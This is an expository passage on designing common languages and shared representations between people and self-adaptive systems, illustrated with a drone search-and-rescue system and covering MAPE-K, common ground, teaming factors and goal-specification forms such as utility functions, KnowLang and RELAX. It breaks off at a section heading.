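# Building a common language between people and self-adaptive systems

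## What a self-adaptive system is and what its people need to exchange with it

A self-adaptive system is a software system that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, so that it keeps meeting its goals. In a typical example from *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 184 practitioners, a control program adds cloud computing capacity when demand rises and removes some to save money when demand falls. People still have to set the system's goals, notice when it pursues them badly and redirect it. To do this, they and the system need a common language in which goals, events and plans mean the same thing on both sides.

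Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users care about, such as serving web pages or flying a search pattern. The managing system watches the managed system and changes it when necessary. Most managing systems follow a design called MAPE-K. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as four functions that share knowledge (the K), which consists of goals, models and records. The first function monitors the managed system and its environment. The second analyses the data to determine whether the system is meeting its goals and, if not, compares the options for change. The third plans the steps that the best option requires, and the fourth executes them.

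### One adaptation, from fog to correction

Drone Response is a search-and-rescue system that uses the loop. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a team of several people and several small drones on one mission. In the river rescue described in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), the drones look for a person in the water and may help responders deliver a flotation device. The operators supervise the drones during the mission, mostly through screens, with hand-held radio controllers as a backup. The developers are the engineers who build and change the software. The project aimed for a large change in working habits, since emergency responders at the time tended to fly drones by hand or program a fixed set of waypoints, according to *Human-Drone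 Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020).

Each drone carries a computer with an onboard pilot. The pilot is a state machine, a set of tasks such as "take off" and "search" together with the events that move the drone from one task to another. At the start of a mission, the drone receives a mission specification and configures its state machine to match. A ground station coordinates the drones and passes messages between them and the operators.

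Suppose fog comes in while a drone is searching. In the monitoring step, a weather model on board detects the poor visibility and publishes an alert. The onboard pilot receives the alert, and the analysis finds that the drone needs to compensate. The plan is to fly lower and slower, and the drone executes it by changing its altitude and speed. These steps draw on knowledge, such as the weather model and the mission specification, that Drone Response spreads across the drones and the ground station.

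A purely automatic loop would end there. In Drone Response, the drone also sends a message explaining what it has done. A ground service uses an estimate of how busy the operators are to determine what kind of alert to show them, if any. An operator who sees the alert knows that a storm is approaching, and directs the drone to return to its original speed but stay at the lower altitude. The drone does so. Its reaction to the fog was reasonable given its data, which did not include the storm.

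### The plan to leave people only the objectives

The first designs gave people a smaller part than this. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced autonomic computing in a speech at Harvard University, and in October the company published a manifesto, *autonomic computing*. In it, IBM argued that software had grown to tens of millions of lines of code, that the industry could not find enough skilled people to run it, and that some decisions had to be made faster than any person could make them. IBM modeled its solution on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. A business owner would set a policy and the system would work out the details. The owner would give instructions in "plainspeak", such as an order to watch competitors and adjust prices and supplies in any market where they were winning.

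In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed an architecture for self-adaptive systems in which an "autonomic manager" monitors, analyses, plans and executes around shared knowledge (the MAPE-K loop). Administrators would supply high-level objectives without specifying how to achieve them. Kephart and Chess expected automated functions to only collect information at first, later suggest actions, and finally make the lower-level decisions themselves, while people made fewer and broader ones. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a research roadmap by de Lemos, Giese and colleagues (2011), still described shifting the human role from operational to strategic.

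Kephart and Chess also recognized that automation would reduce human error in general but greatly magnify the consequences of an error in a goal. Such an error would be hard to trace, because a policy affects the system's behaviour only indirectly. Even an instruction as simple as "maximize utility" requires someone to write a formula that weighs many qualities against one another. They concluded that people need better ways to state goals, and that systems need to behave reasonably when the goals are wrong. In some cases, such as an overload, the system would tell the operators about the problem and offer alternatives. Their plan therefore already included communication from the system back to its people, as a safeguard for exceptional cases.

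### Why people came back in

Evidence that people would need more than this came from watching administrators at work. For *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), Barrett, Maglio and colleagues visited large computer service centres in the United States, where they followed database and web administrators and collected nearly 200 hours of video. In one case, Christine, a database administrator, was rehearsing an unfamiliar operation with a colleague, Mike, when they accidentally deleted a semicolon while editing a script. The script failed, they stopped it by hand, and they wrongly concluded that it had created a faulty table. They spent a long time trying to delete this nonexistent table because the error messages suggested a mistake in their delete command. Returning the system to its starting point took more than an hour.

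The systems in these field studies were conventional, so what Barrett and colleagues wrote about autonomic systems is a forecast, though a plausible one. With a conventional system, people mistype commands, skip steps or misread responses. With a system that acts on high-level policies, the person and the computer may also interpret the policy differently. Barrett and colleagues therefore asked for ways to build common ground, meaning knowledge that both sides share and know they share, about what high-level commands mean. From research on aircraft cockpits, they also borrowed three questions that an operator should always be able to answer: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next?

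Automation can make those questions harder to answer. Operators who only watch become less vigilant, and designers hide details they consider irrelevant. When something fails, the operator must quickly understand a complex system in an unexpected state. *Dealing with Ghosts* (Russell, Maglio and colleagues, 2003) therefore concludes that users must be able to understand the actions a system takes on its own, and to review, revise and alter them.

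Practitioners in industry want some of this control. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reports what researchers at a 2022 symposium concluded from survey answers by 113 practitioners. They concluded that people should supervise the system, so that it earns trust and nobody misuses it or stops using it, but should not take part in every adaptation, because they would become a bottleneck. The demand for better interaction is well documented in the survey answers, but the exact form of supervision is more the researchers' interpretation. Of 90 coded comments on problems where practitioners would welcome researchers' help, 18 concerned user interaction, about as many as concerned data or guarantees. Of 66 comments on unused opportunities, only 5 concerned human involvement, and 4 of those were about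 personalisation.

### In the loop, on the loop, and as a team-mate

The literature distinguishes three roles for people, which the example of the drone in fog illustrates. A person in the loop makes decisions at key points, and the system cannot continue without them. The drone would detect the fog, ask whether to descend, and wait. A person on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself. The drone would descend, and the operator would decide whether and when to intervene. Human-machine teaming, as Cleland-Huang and colleagues use the term, goes further because information and requests for help flow in both directions. The drone would descend and explain why, the ground station would consider the operator's workload before raising an alert, and the operator would report the storm.

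Each role has drawbacks. A single drone that asks permission hovers for a few seconds, but with six drones in fog, the operator becomes the bottleneck that practitioners complain about. Supervision from outside the loop removes the queue but brings back the passive watcher whom Barrett and colleagues worried about. Teaming demands the most from the common language, because the system and the person each need usable information about the other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that earlier proposals for dialogue between people and self-managing systems took their examples from information systems, where people have time to think. Drone operators have less time, because the drone keeps flying while they read.

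One system can use several of these roles at once. Drone Response lets a drone choose its own altitude in fog but has a person confirm a possible sighting of the victim. The choice of role for each decision depends on how quickly the decision must be made, how much harm a mistake would do and who has the relevant knowledge.

### Three exchanges

Whatever role people play, they and the system need to exchange three kinds of information. The first is state, which covers what each drone is doing and perceiving and what the operators are able to attend to. The second is an evaluation of results, such as whether the search is meeting its goals and whether flying lower improved matters. The third is goals and plans, so that they can agree on what the mission is for and what the drones will do next. The three cockpit questions cover much of the first kind and some of the others, but operators can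 use them only to get information from the system, not to supply any.

The software itself needs much of the same information. According to *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models* (2018), a language for describing adaptation must be able to express, among other things, the system's current goals, the conditions for evaluating the running system, and the results of that evaluation. If the managing system already stores these explicitly, a designer can show them to the operator, but a form that is convenient for the loop may be useless to a person in a hurry.

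Li and colleagues arrive at a similar division from another side. They reviewed how generative AI, chiefly large language models, could help people work with self-adaptive systems, and they sorted the literature by the purpose of involving people at all. They found three:

- Preference acquisition, where the system learns what people want. People figure here mainly as stakeholders whom the system should satisfy. In one project a language model turns a remark such as "I have back pain today" into a numerical cost for certain tasks, which a planning program can then use when it shares out work between a person and a robot.
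- Transparency, where people come to understand what the system does and intends, so that they can spot its errors.
- Collaboration, where people take an active part, by correcting the system or by doing the share of the work that suits them better.

Preference acquisition helps people and the system agree on goals, transparency helps them exchange state and results, and collaboration depends on agreeing about plans. Li and colleagues' survey found little work on conflicts between preferences, such as cost against efficiency, although such trade-offs are central to self-adaptation. In a 2024 study of language models that detected and explained anomalies in system logs, six experienced engineers rated the explanations 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, but the detection reached an average F1 score of only 0.412, where 1 is perfect. Current models are far stronger than those of 2024,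 but whenever a system explains itself, people can still approve of readable explanations even when the judgements behind them are often wrong.

### What makes a representation shared

A shared representation is a description of the system, its goals or its plans that both people and the system can read, act on and correct. A map of the search area, a list of goals or a diagram of a drone's tasks can be one. A screen that people can only look at does not qualify, nor does a rule that exists only in program code. For De Lemos and colleagues, a basic design decision is whether a system represents its environment and itself explicitly, as graphs, formulas or limits, or leaves them implicit in the code. If the fog rule exists only as a few lines inside the onboard pilot, an operator can see the drone descend but has no description of the rule to question or change.

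Four properties make a representation shared. One is a common vocabulary, with terms that suit both the people and the system. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) states that a language between people and software agents should align with people's mental models and with the system's internal logic. If a system chooses its actions by maximising an expected reward, the language needs a way to express actions and rewards, even though rescuers don't think in those terms.

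The two sides also need to agree on what each term means. "Low visibility" may be a threshold on a sensor reading for the drone, while for the operator it may mean that a swimmer in a dark jacket would go unnoticed. Translating between the two loses information. *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2019), the report of a research seminar, noted that turning human goals into goals a machine can process took a lot of manual work and dropped details that would have improved the system's performance, and it named this as an open problem.

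A live link to the system keeps the description accurate. Designers often provide this link with a runtime model, a description that stays up to date with the running system and lets people change that system. The administrators whom Barrett and colleagues followed cared more about up-to-date information than about appearance. One preferred typed commands to graphical tools because the graphical tools updated their state less often. The link is never perfect on a mission. Drone Response guarantees that each command is delivered to the drones exactly once, but it does not guarantee delivery of their status reports. An operator may therefore be looking at old information, and a good display shows how old it is.

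Finally, the representation needs to let people reply. In *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You! Initiative and Interaction in Autonomic Systems* (2005), Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues compared a self-managing system to a subordinate with standing orders and considerable freedom. They proposed that its messages include a choice of actions, so that a person can answer where the question arrived. The paper is a position paper without a user study, and its suggestion to treat silence after a notification as approval looks risky in a rescue. Drone Response treats slow responses as a possible sign that an operator is overloaded, which is safer when lives depend on the answer.

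The form of the description also limits how people can reply. The operator in the fog could restore the speed and keep the altitude because the system treated them as separate settings. If the drone had reported only that it had entered "fog mode", the operator would have had to accept or cancel all the changes together, and either choice would have been worse.

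## Decide what both sides must know, and see why that is hard

Every shared representation depends on a designer's decisions about what both sides should know, such as the decision to give the drone in the fog separate settings for speed and altitude. The best-developed guide to these decisions comes from research on how people cooperate. Its central concept is common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that Barrett and colleagues wanted people and systems to build.

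### What cooperating people know about each other

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, took the concept of common ground from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation and applied it to relay races, road traffic, football coaching and automation. They call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on one another. The parties need to predict one another, redirect one another when conditions change, and maintain their common ground. They also need a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement that each party will give up some of its immediate goals, help to repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver who leads a friend home in convoy slows down and passes up a shorter but more complicated route.

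Common ground includes what the parties knew beforehand, what has happened since they began and what they can observe now. For teams, Klein and colleagues single out five subjects: each member's role, the routines the team can carry out, each member's skills, their goals, and their "stance", which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. A low battery or a fogged lens limits a drone much as fatigue limits a person, so its operator needs to know about it.

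Common ground erodes as the situation changes, because people see different data and interpret them differently. Klein and colleagues describe one breakdown that they met repeatedly. One person assumes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't know it and doesn't realize that they should, so they don't ask, and the first person takes their silence as confirmation. In a flight simulation, researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing. The captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the plane, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer was struggling to keep the plane level, but he assumed that the others knew about the leak and said no because he was managing. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

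The same breakdown occurs between people and machines. In another simulation, pilots programmed a landing approach with several altitude limits. Air traffic control then changed the runway, and when the pilots entered the new one, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. A human co-pilot would have kept the limits, since the change of runway had nothing to do with them. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed the deletion, and 12 of the other 14 noticed it too late to stay within the limits.

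Klein and colleagues concluded that no automation then foreseeable could fully enter a Basic Compact, and that future systems might at best resemble a young child on a team. They also cited Clancey, who took a stricter view and would call such systems assistants, keeping the word "teamwork" for people. Current AI systems converse far better than anything available in 2004, but better conversation alone would not have prevented the altitude problem, which was caused by a design decision about which instructions the computer kept and which changes it announced.

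The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc developed a related concept, the common frame of reference, while studying air traffic control. In one simulation, two radar controllers managed heavy traffic in a single sector, and an analysis of their conversation showed that building and updating this frame was a crucial part of their cooperation. The frame covers both the traffic and the controllers' own activity, including their goals, plans and division of work. Hoc's concept is useful for checking what a display contains. For example, a map of the drones is incomplete if it leaves out which operator is responsible for which drone. Clark's concept adds a second check, whether each side knows that the other has the information. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) lists maintaining common ground as one of three ways to improve such teams, along with monitoring the operator's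 condition and sharing out the work.

Neither concept requires both sides to know the same things. Klein and colleagues note that different viewpoints can improve a team's performance because its members have to reconcile them. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) allows differences but not contradictions over key aims and methods. In its example, an online community's classifier rewards terse, punitive replies, while the manager wants to mentor newcomers. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), which concerns moral responsibility for AI systems, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues similarly ask that people and AI have compatible representations. A designer can therefore start with the decisions where a gap in knowledge would put the two sides in conflict.

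### Eight factors to design for

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of research into requirements for engineers. The guide comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Two of its ten themes, information presentation and the design process, concern the designer's own work. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) built the other eight into the MAPE-K loop as "teaming factors".

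| Factor | What it means | Example in a river search |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each side can see what the other is doing and how far it has got | A diagram shows which drones are searching and which are on standby |
| Predictability | People can foresee what the system will do next | The map shows the strip that each drone will search next |
| Directing attention | The system alerts people to critical problems | A possible sighting appears ahead of routine messages |
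| Exploring solutions | Both sides can propose and compare options | Operators compare two search routes in a simulation |
| Adaptability | Both sides can change course when something unexpected happens | The ground station sends fewer alerts when operators respond more slowly |
| Directability | People can redirect the system's activities and priorities | An operator sends a drone to the opposite bank |
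| Calibrated trust | People can tell when to rely on the system | Each sighting comes with a reliability score |
| Common ground | Both sides share relevant beliefs, assumptions and intentions | Drones and operators use the same description of the victim's clothing |

Cleland-Huang and colleagues applied the factors to people as well as to the software. For observability, for example, the software also collects data about operators' workload and response times. But the factors can conflict. Klein and colleagues warn that a more adaptable machine is less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adjust their own habits to a system that keeps adjusting to them. The factors come from a review of research, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate them with their own system, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of quality.

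### Six reasons why it is hard

Translating human goals for a machine can lose detail, whether the goals become simple settings on a screen or formulas in logic. Klein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants the least confusing route. A route planner can offer the fastest route, the shortest, or one without highways, but "least confusing" depends on which streets and landmarks this traveller already knows. Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019), in *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)*, report a plan to identify the levels between a person's goal and a goal that a machine can carry out, find what is lost at each level, and keep it in a form the system can use. A designer should suspect this problem when people reject results that meet every stated goal, or keep using the radio to add details that don't fit any field on the screen.

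People and self-adaptive systems work at different speeds, which causes trouble even when the goal is clear. While a person reads, thinks and chooses, a static picture of the system can go out of date, within seconds or even milliseconds according to Cleland-Huang and colleagues. The operator may then plan from old data or intervene after the drone has finished the action. For example, an operator might ask for video from a drone that has just turned for home and switched off its cameras to save power. Drone Response handles this by tracking which actions are possible at each moment and enabling or disabling buttons to match. Without such tracking, the command log will contain orders that arrived too late or applied to a state the system had already left.

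The people around a system also need different levels of detail. After the fog, the rescue commander, who uses the results of the search, wants to know how much of the riverbank remains. The operator wants to know which drone is flying lower and why. A developer checking the weather model needs the sensor reading and the threshold that triggered the change. One message for all of them would give the commander too many numbers or leave the developer with nothing to check. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experts in each role, so that the views of one or two people do not skew the requirements. If operators regularly call developers to ask what a message means, or keep private notes on what the codes mean, the system is using one level of detail for everybody.

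More reporting does not solve these problems, because reading the reports takes effort too. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation usually cannot save people mental work if they must stay aware of everything it does and why. Someone who follows every step and every reason redoes much of the thinking. Klein and colleagues compare automation to a five-year-old who helps with the dishes, because the adult washes less but has to supervise the child. Miller proposes letting delegation determine what the system reports. An operator who hands over a search together with its goals and limits already knows roughly what to expect, so the drone can leave out routine matters and report departures from the agreement. Miller and others have built delegation systems on this idea, including Playbook.

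The argument is convincing for what a system sends unasked, but it doesn't rule out details that people can look up. It also depends on both sides working from the same agreement. The flight computer that deleted the altitude limits would have had nothing to report under such a rule, because it was following its current instructions exactly. A system that reports only exceptions must therefore also announce any change to the limits that define an exception. Signs of too much reporting are that operators dismiss alerts without opening them, mute them, or take longer and longer to respond.

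Sometimes people have not settled their goals, so there is no finished goal to translate. Cleland-Huang and colleagues note that dropping a flotation device could get in the way if rescuers in a boat are about to reach the victim. Until that happens, a commander may not have considered how close the boat has to be to call off the drop. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (2024) proposes that the person and the AI work out the criteria for a plan together. In its travel example, an AI agent that has read many online reviews points out patterns in hotels' refusals of bookings, and an experienced travel agent steers it towards certain means of transport. Unsettled goals are easy to confuse with badly translated ones. A person whose goal was badly translated rejects the result for the same reason each time, while a person whose goal is unsettled gives different answers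 to the same question or changes the instruction after seeing what it leads to.

The last difficulty comes from systems that learn their own categories. Suppose a drone's vision network responds the same way to wet rocks, sun glare and dark jackets because their images share some statistical pattern. The pattern may affect every decision the drone makes about what to inspect, yet rescuers have no word for it. If the software labels it "possible person", the operator will assume the label means what a rescuer would mean by it. One sign of this problem is that people can recognise the system's errors but can't describe any feature they have in common. Another is that experienced operators can't predict when the system will next use a label.

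### Two lists of requirements

Researchers have published requirements for languages on each side of this gap. *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models*, by Vogel and Giese, concerns the descriptions that a managing system uses to analyse a situation and plan a change. It lists 17 requirements for the language of these descriptions and 6 for the software that runs it.

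Eleven of the language requirements concern content. Besides goals, evaluation conditions and evaluation results, the language must express qualities such as performance or security, and preferences among goals and qualities. It needs access to the models that describe the running system, and to events that show where something has changed. For planning, it must describe the available changes, the conditions under which each one applies, and their costs and benefits. Finally, it should keep a history of decisions. The other six concern the quality of the language:

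- modular descriptions at several levels of abstraction
- a clear distinction between operations that change the running system and those that do not
- adjustable parameters
- enough formality to allow automatic checking
- independence from any one way of modelling the system
- ease of use for the software engineers who write the descriptions

The software that runs these descriptions should keep the models consistent with the system, work in small steps that it can undo, and handle urgent conditions first. It should also support both quick reactions and slower planning, and accept changes to the descriptions while it runs.

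*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* describes HATCL, the Human-Agent Teaming Communication Language, which covers messages between people and machines. Its developers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, used it in a prototype with a simulated swarm of surveillance drones. They set four requirements:

- The language must represent the different levels of abstraction at which people and machines handle information.
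- It must allow "soft directives", instructions to which the machine can respond with a problem or an alternative. A drone that receives an order to return to the command post might report that its battery is too low, propose waiting because the route is under fire, or ask whether to finish taking a photograph first.
- It must express work agreements without ambiguity. These are obligations and prohibitions, such as a rule that a drone may not fly over a village.
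- It must connect each message to whatever the machine uses internally, through links called semantic anchors. A neural network needs different anchors from a system of rules.

HATCL has ten types of message. Some inform, ask or request, some propose, accept, reject or cancel an agreement, and two report that the receiver has or has not understood. The developers admit that it is still hard to define exactly what a soft directive means.

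Both lists require precision, several levels of abstraction and a link to the system's internals. They differ on who reads the language. Vogel and Giese require ease of use only for software engineers, and they don't require a way to refuse an instruction or confirm that somebody has understood it. HATCL's requirements cover both sides of a conversation, but they leave out the costs and benefits of each option and a history of past decisions. A message could include that information only if the system had stored it.

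That storage matters to operators as well as engineers. Vogel and Giese assessed Stitch, a language for routine system administration, and found that it uses the results of its evaluations to choose a response but doesn't record them explicitly. An operator who later asks why the system acted may learn which response it chose but not what the analysis found. Vogel and Giese rated a second language, Story Diagrams, as fully supporting all eleven content requirements. Their comparison is uneven, since they judged Stitch from published descriptions and Story Diagrams from their own experience with it. The two lists are most useful together, because Vogel and Giese's covers what the system should store and HATCL's covers how people and the system should talk about it.

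### Precise for one side, useless to the other

A precise language can still leave an operator uninformed. Vogel and Giese give the example of a condition that compares a component's response time with a maximum. The software can evaluate this condition correctly thousands of times, but an administrator who reads it learns neither why someone chose that maximum nor whether customers notice when the response time exceeds it. HATCL's sample message, in which a person queries a ground robot about vehicles, is a similar case. The query's content is a short expression made of symbols and the word "vehicles", which a program can process directly but a soldier would be unlikely to write during a house search.

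Ordinary language, by contrast, leaves out details that a machine needs. "Secure the area" is clear to a trained soldier, who knows what threats to expect and when the job is finished. A drone needs flight paths, sensor settings and a condition for stopping. HATCL's developers therefore place a separate software module between the person and the drone to translate the order. The module has to fill in what a human colleague would know from common ground, and it can get this wrong. If there is time, it should show the person its interpretation before the drone acts, for instance by drawing the planned patrol on the map.

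Each side can keep its own language. The operator can ask for a "thorough" search while the drone uses a required percentage of overlap between images, provided that both have access to the link between the two and the operator can change it. An operator who sees a poor search can then ask whether the drone fell short of the required overlap or whether the requirement was too low.

### A worksheet for one decision

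A designer can apply these ideas to one decision at a time, such as how to handle a possible sighting of a victim during a river search. In the procedure Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe, the drone's vision software gives each detected person two scores. The confidence score is the probability that the classification is correct. The reliability score accounts for noise in the image and for differences between the current scene and the training data. When reliability is low, the drone alerts an operator, who watches the video and selects "confirm" or "reject". If the operator doesn't answer within a waiting period, the system logs the failure and responsibility returns to the drone.

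The designer must still choose how long the drone waits for the operator and what it does when that time runs out. The waiting time depends partly on the river's current. Suppose the drone hovers over a person drifting at 1 metre per second, and its camera covers a strip 40 metres long with the person in the middle. The person will leave the picture after drifting 20 metres, so the operator has about 20 seconds to respond. A drone that follows the person can wait longer, but this uses battery power and leaves less time for the rest of the search. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone should not treat the silence as rejection, because leaving a real victim is far worse than inspecting a floating log twice.

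The worksheet below also adds a third answer, "cannot tell". With only two buttons, an unsure operator has to send the drone a definite answer without knowing whether it is right.

| Question | Entry for a low-reliability sighting |
|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Whether the object in the water is the missing person |
| What must the drone tell the operator? | Live video with the object marked; its position and the time of detection; both scores in plain terms, such as "probably a person, but glare makes this unreliable"; the time left to answer; what the drone will do without an answer |
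| What must the operator tell the drone? | Before the search: the victim's clothing and the places where witnesses reported a sighting. At the sighting: "confirm", "reject" or "cannot tell". If a rescue boat is close: do not drop the flotation device |
| How fast? | The alert appears at once, ahead of routine messages. The operator answers within 20 seconds if the drone is hovering. The drone acknowledges the answer immediately |
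| What happens without an answer? | The drone marks the position, keeps the object in view as long as its battery limit allows, and alerts a second operator |
| What can stay unsaid? | Speed, altitude and battery level while they are within agreed limits; routine progress of the other drones; the operator's reasons, until after the mission |
| What would show that the worksheet is wrong? | Operators often let the time run out, reverse their answers, or ask for the same missing detail before answering |

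## Write goals that people can state and the system can act on

The worksheet for a possible sighting specifies what information a drone and its operator must exchange about one decision. A drone makes most of its decisions without an operator's input, so people also have to state its goals in advance. Engineers have devised several forms for stating goals, which differ in how much the person must know about the machine and how much the machine can work out by itself. The table applies each form to the river search.

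| Form | Example | What the person must know | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for action | If visibility drops below 100 metres, descend to 20 metres and slow down | The right response to each condition | Whether the rule applies now |
| Target condition | Keep image detail at 2 centimetres per pixel or finer | What counts as acceptable | Which settings meet the target |
| Utility function | Score each flight plan on safety, speed and energy | How much each quality matters | The best plan available |
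| Goal model | To find the person, cover the water and check every sighting | Why each task exists and what could replace it | Which alternatives still serve the main goal |
| Relaxable requirement | Photograph each stretch as close as possible to every 10 minutes | Which requirements may bend | How nearly the drones meet the requirement |
| KnowLang policy | In fog, prefer flying lower to using thermal cameras | Which responses suit which situations, and how likely they are to work | The response most likely to suit the situation |
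| Temporal logic formula | After a low-battery warning, do not search until recharged | The required order of events | Whether a plan could ever break the requirement |

### Rules, targets and scores

A rule for action gives people the most direct control. An operator who knows a drone's fog rule can predict what it will do. But whoever writes such a rule must know the system's low-level details, as Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues point out in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*. Rules also need more exceptions than their writers expect. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart (2005) gives the example of a policy of patching an operating system every four months. Even this simple-looking policy needs exceptions, because administrators have good reasons to postpone a patch, such as doubts about software compatibility or a system too busy to take offline. Kephart concluded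 from studies of administrators at work that people would have to develop policies in many rounds.

With a target condition, the person states the result and leaves the method to the system. The drone in fog can then choose any altitude and speed that keep its pictures sharp enough. But a target only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, so the drone can't use it to find the best of several settings that meet it, or the least harmful setting when none does.

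A utility function gives every outcome a number, so the system can rank the outcomes. To use it, the system also needs a model that predicts the outcome of each option. Walsh and colleagues built a prototype data centre on this principle. Each application had a utility function based on measures of the service its users received, such as response time. Local software calculated how much value the application would gain from each possible number of servers, and a central program divided the servers to maximise the total value.

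The same method could divide three drones between two stretches of river. Suppose that one, two or three drones are worth 50, 70 or 80 points on the upper stretch and 40, 65 or 75 on the lower one. The best division is one drone upstream and two downstream, which earns 115 points, compared with 110 for two upstream and one downstream. The program that divides the drones needs no information about currents or trees, because the local software has already accounted for them in the points. The commander only has to set values for search results, not for drones.

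Kephart saw utility functions as a possible common language for all the parts of a self-managing system. In one of his examples, a database needs 25% more bandwidth to answer queries on time, while its daily backup must start at once and run at high priority. Software cannot easily determine whether these demands conflict, because they are expressed in different terms. A common scale of value would make them comparable. However, Kephart objected that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to specify.

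### Reasons and alternatives

A utility function represents what matters to people but not why. A goal model adds the reasons, usually as a tree in which a broad goal divides into narrower ones. The narrower goals may all be necessary, or they may be alternatives. "Find the missing person" might require both "cover the water" and "check every sighting", and the drones might cover the water with either daylight or thermal cameras. Vassev (2015), in *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang*, recommends asking "why?" about a known goal to find broader ones and "how?" to find narrower ones.

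If fog makes the daylight cameras useless, the software can search the tree and find that thermal cameras would still cover the water. If no drone carries a thermal camera, the software can follow the tree upwards and warn that the main goal is at risk. An operator can trace the same path on the diagram. Vassev suggests using goal models this way, to show users the current configuration beside its alternatives and to explain proposed changes in terms of goals. However, a plain goal tree contains no amounts, so it cannot show whether a thermal search of the whole river is better than a daylight search of half of it.

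KnowLang, Vassev's formal language for describing what a system knows, adds situations and probabilities. A goal in KnowLang is a change to a desired state, for example from "stretch not searched" to "stretch searched". A situation consists of the current state, the actions that led to it and the actions now possible. A policy connects goals and situations with conditions and actions. When several policies suit a situation, engineers can give each a probability, which the reasoning software uses to choose between them. They might start with 0.7 for flying lower in fog and 0.3 for switching to thermal cameras. The software recalculates the probabilities after each action, so if low flights keep producing poor pictures, it eventually switches to the thermal cameras.

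KnowLang therefore lets engineers state an initial belief that experience can correct. The drawback for operators is that a drone that descended in fog last month may respond differently today, even though nobody has rewritten its policies. A display should show the current probabilities and what changed them. Vassev and colleagues have applied the language to a European Space Agency mission to Mercury and a cloud computing platform, among other cases. Vassev describes these as proofs of concept, so they are evidence of what KnowLang can express, but not of whether operators can read it.

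### Requirements that may bend

Engineers often write a requirement as a fixed value, such as a maximum delay, even though the system would still be useful slightly beyond it. Gerasimou and colleagues note that such values can rule out workable options. *RELAX* presents a structured form of English in which engineers mark the requirements that may bend. For each requirement, they first ask whether it must always hold. If it must, it remains an "invariant" with the plain verb SHALL. If not, they look for conditions that could prevent the system from meeting it, and add a phrase such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE. Four further entries record what the requirement depends on. A relaxed requirement for the river search could read:

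- **Requirement:** The drones SHALL photograph each stretch of water AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 10 minutes.
- **ENV** (what matters in the environment): the time since the last clear photograph of each stretch
- **MON** (what the system can monitor): drone positions and camera images
- **REL** (how the two are related): positions and images together show which stretches the drones have photographed clearly
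- **DEP** (effects on other requirements): longer intervals save battery power but delay the discovery of a person

Separating ENV from MON guards against the common mistake of treating a measurement as the thing it is meant to measure. *RELAX* gives the example of a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow who must drink enough. Sensors in her cups measure how much liquid leaves them, but she sometimes uses a cup to water the flowers. Engineers who write down only the measurement may not notice that a goal about emptying cups differs from a goal about Mary's drinking.

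RELAX defines its phrases in fuzzy logic, which grades from 0 to 1 how well something fits a description. Suppose an interval of 10 minutes has grade 1, and the grade of a longer interval is 10 divided by its length in minutes. An interval of 12.5 minutes then has grade 0.8, and one of 20 minutes has grade 0.5. The grade expresses how well the drone's known time of 20 minutes counts as "close to 10", not the probability that it took that long. The system can use the grades to compare plans that all miss the ideal.

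People who use such phrases need to add their own limits. In RELAX's definitions, the grade approaches 0 as the delay grows but never reaches it, so even a drone that returns after three hours complies to a small degree. A commander who cannot accept more than 20 minutes needs a second, invariant requirement that sets this maximum.

*A goal-based modeling approach to develop requirements of an adaptive system* (Cheng, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) uses RELAX inside a goal model, where each relaxed requirement stays attached to its purpose. The smart-home case tested what the language can express more than how well people use it. RELAX's developers worked from an existing description of the home and inferred which requirements were invariant, although they say stakeholders should make that decision.

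### Turn several people's preferences into weights

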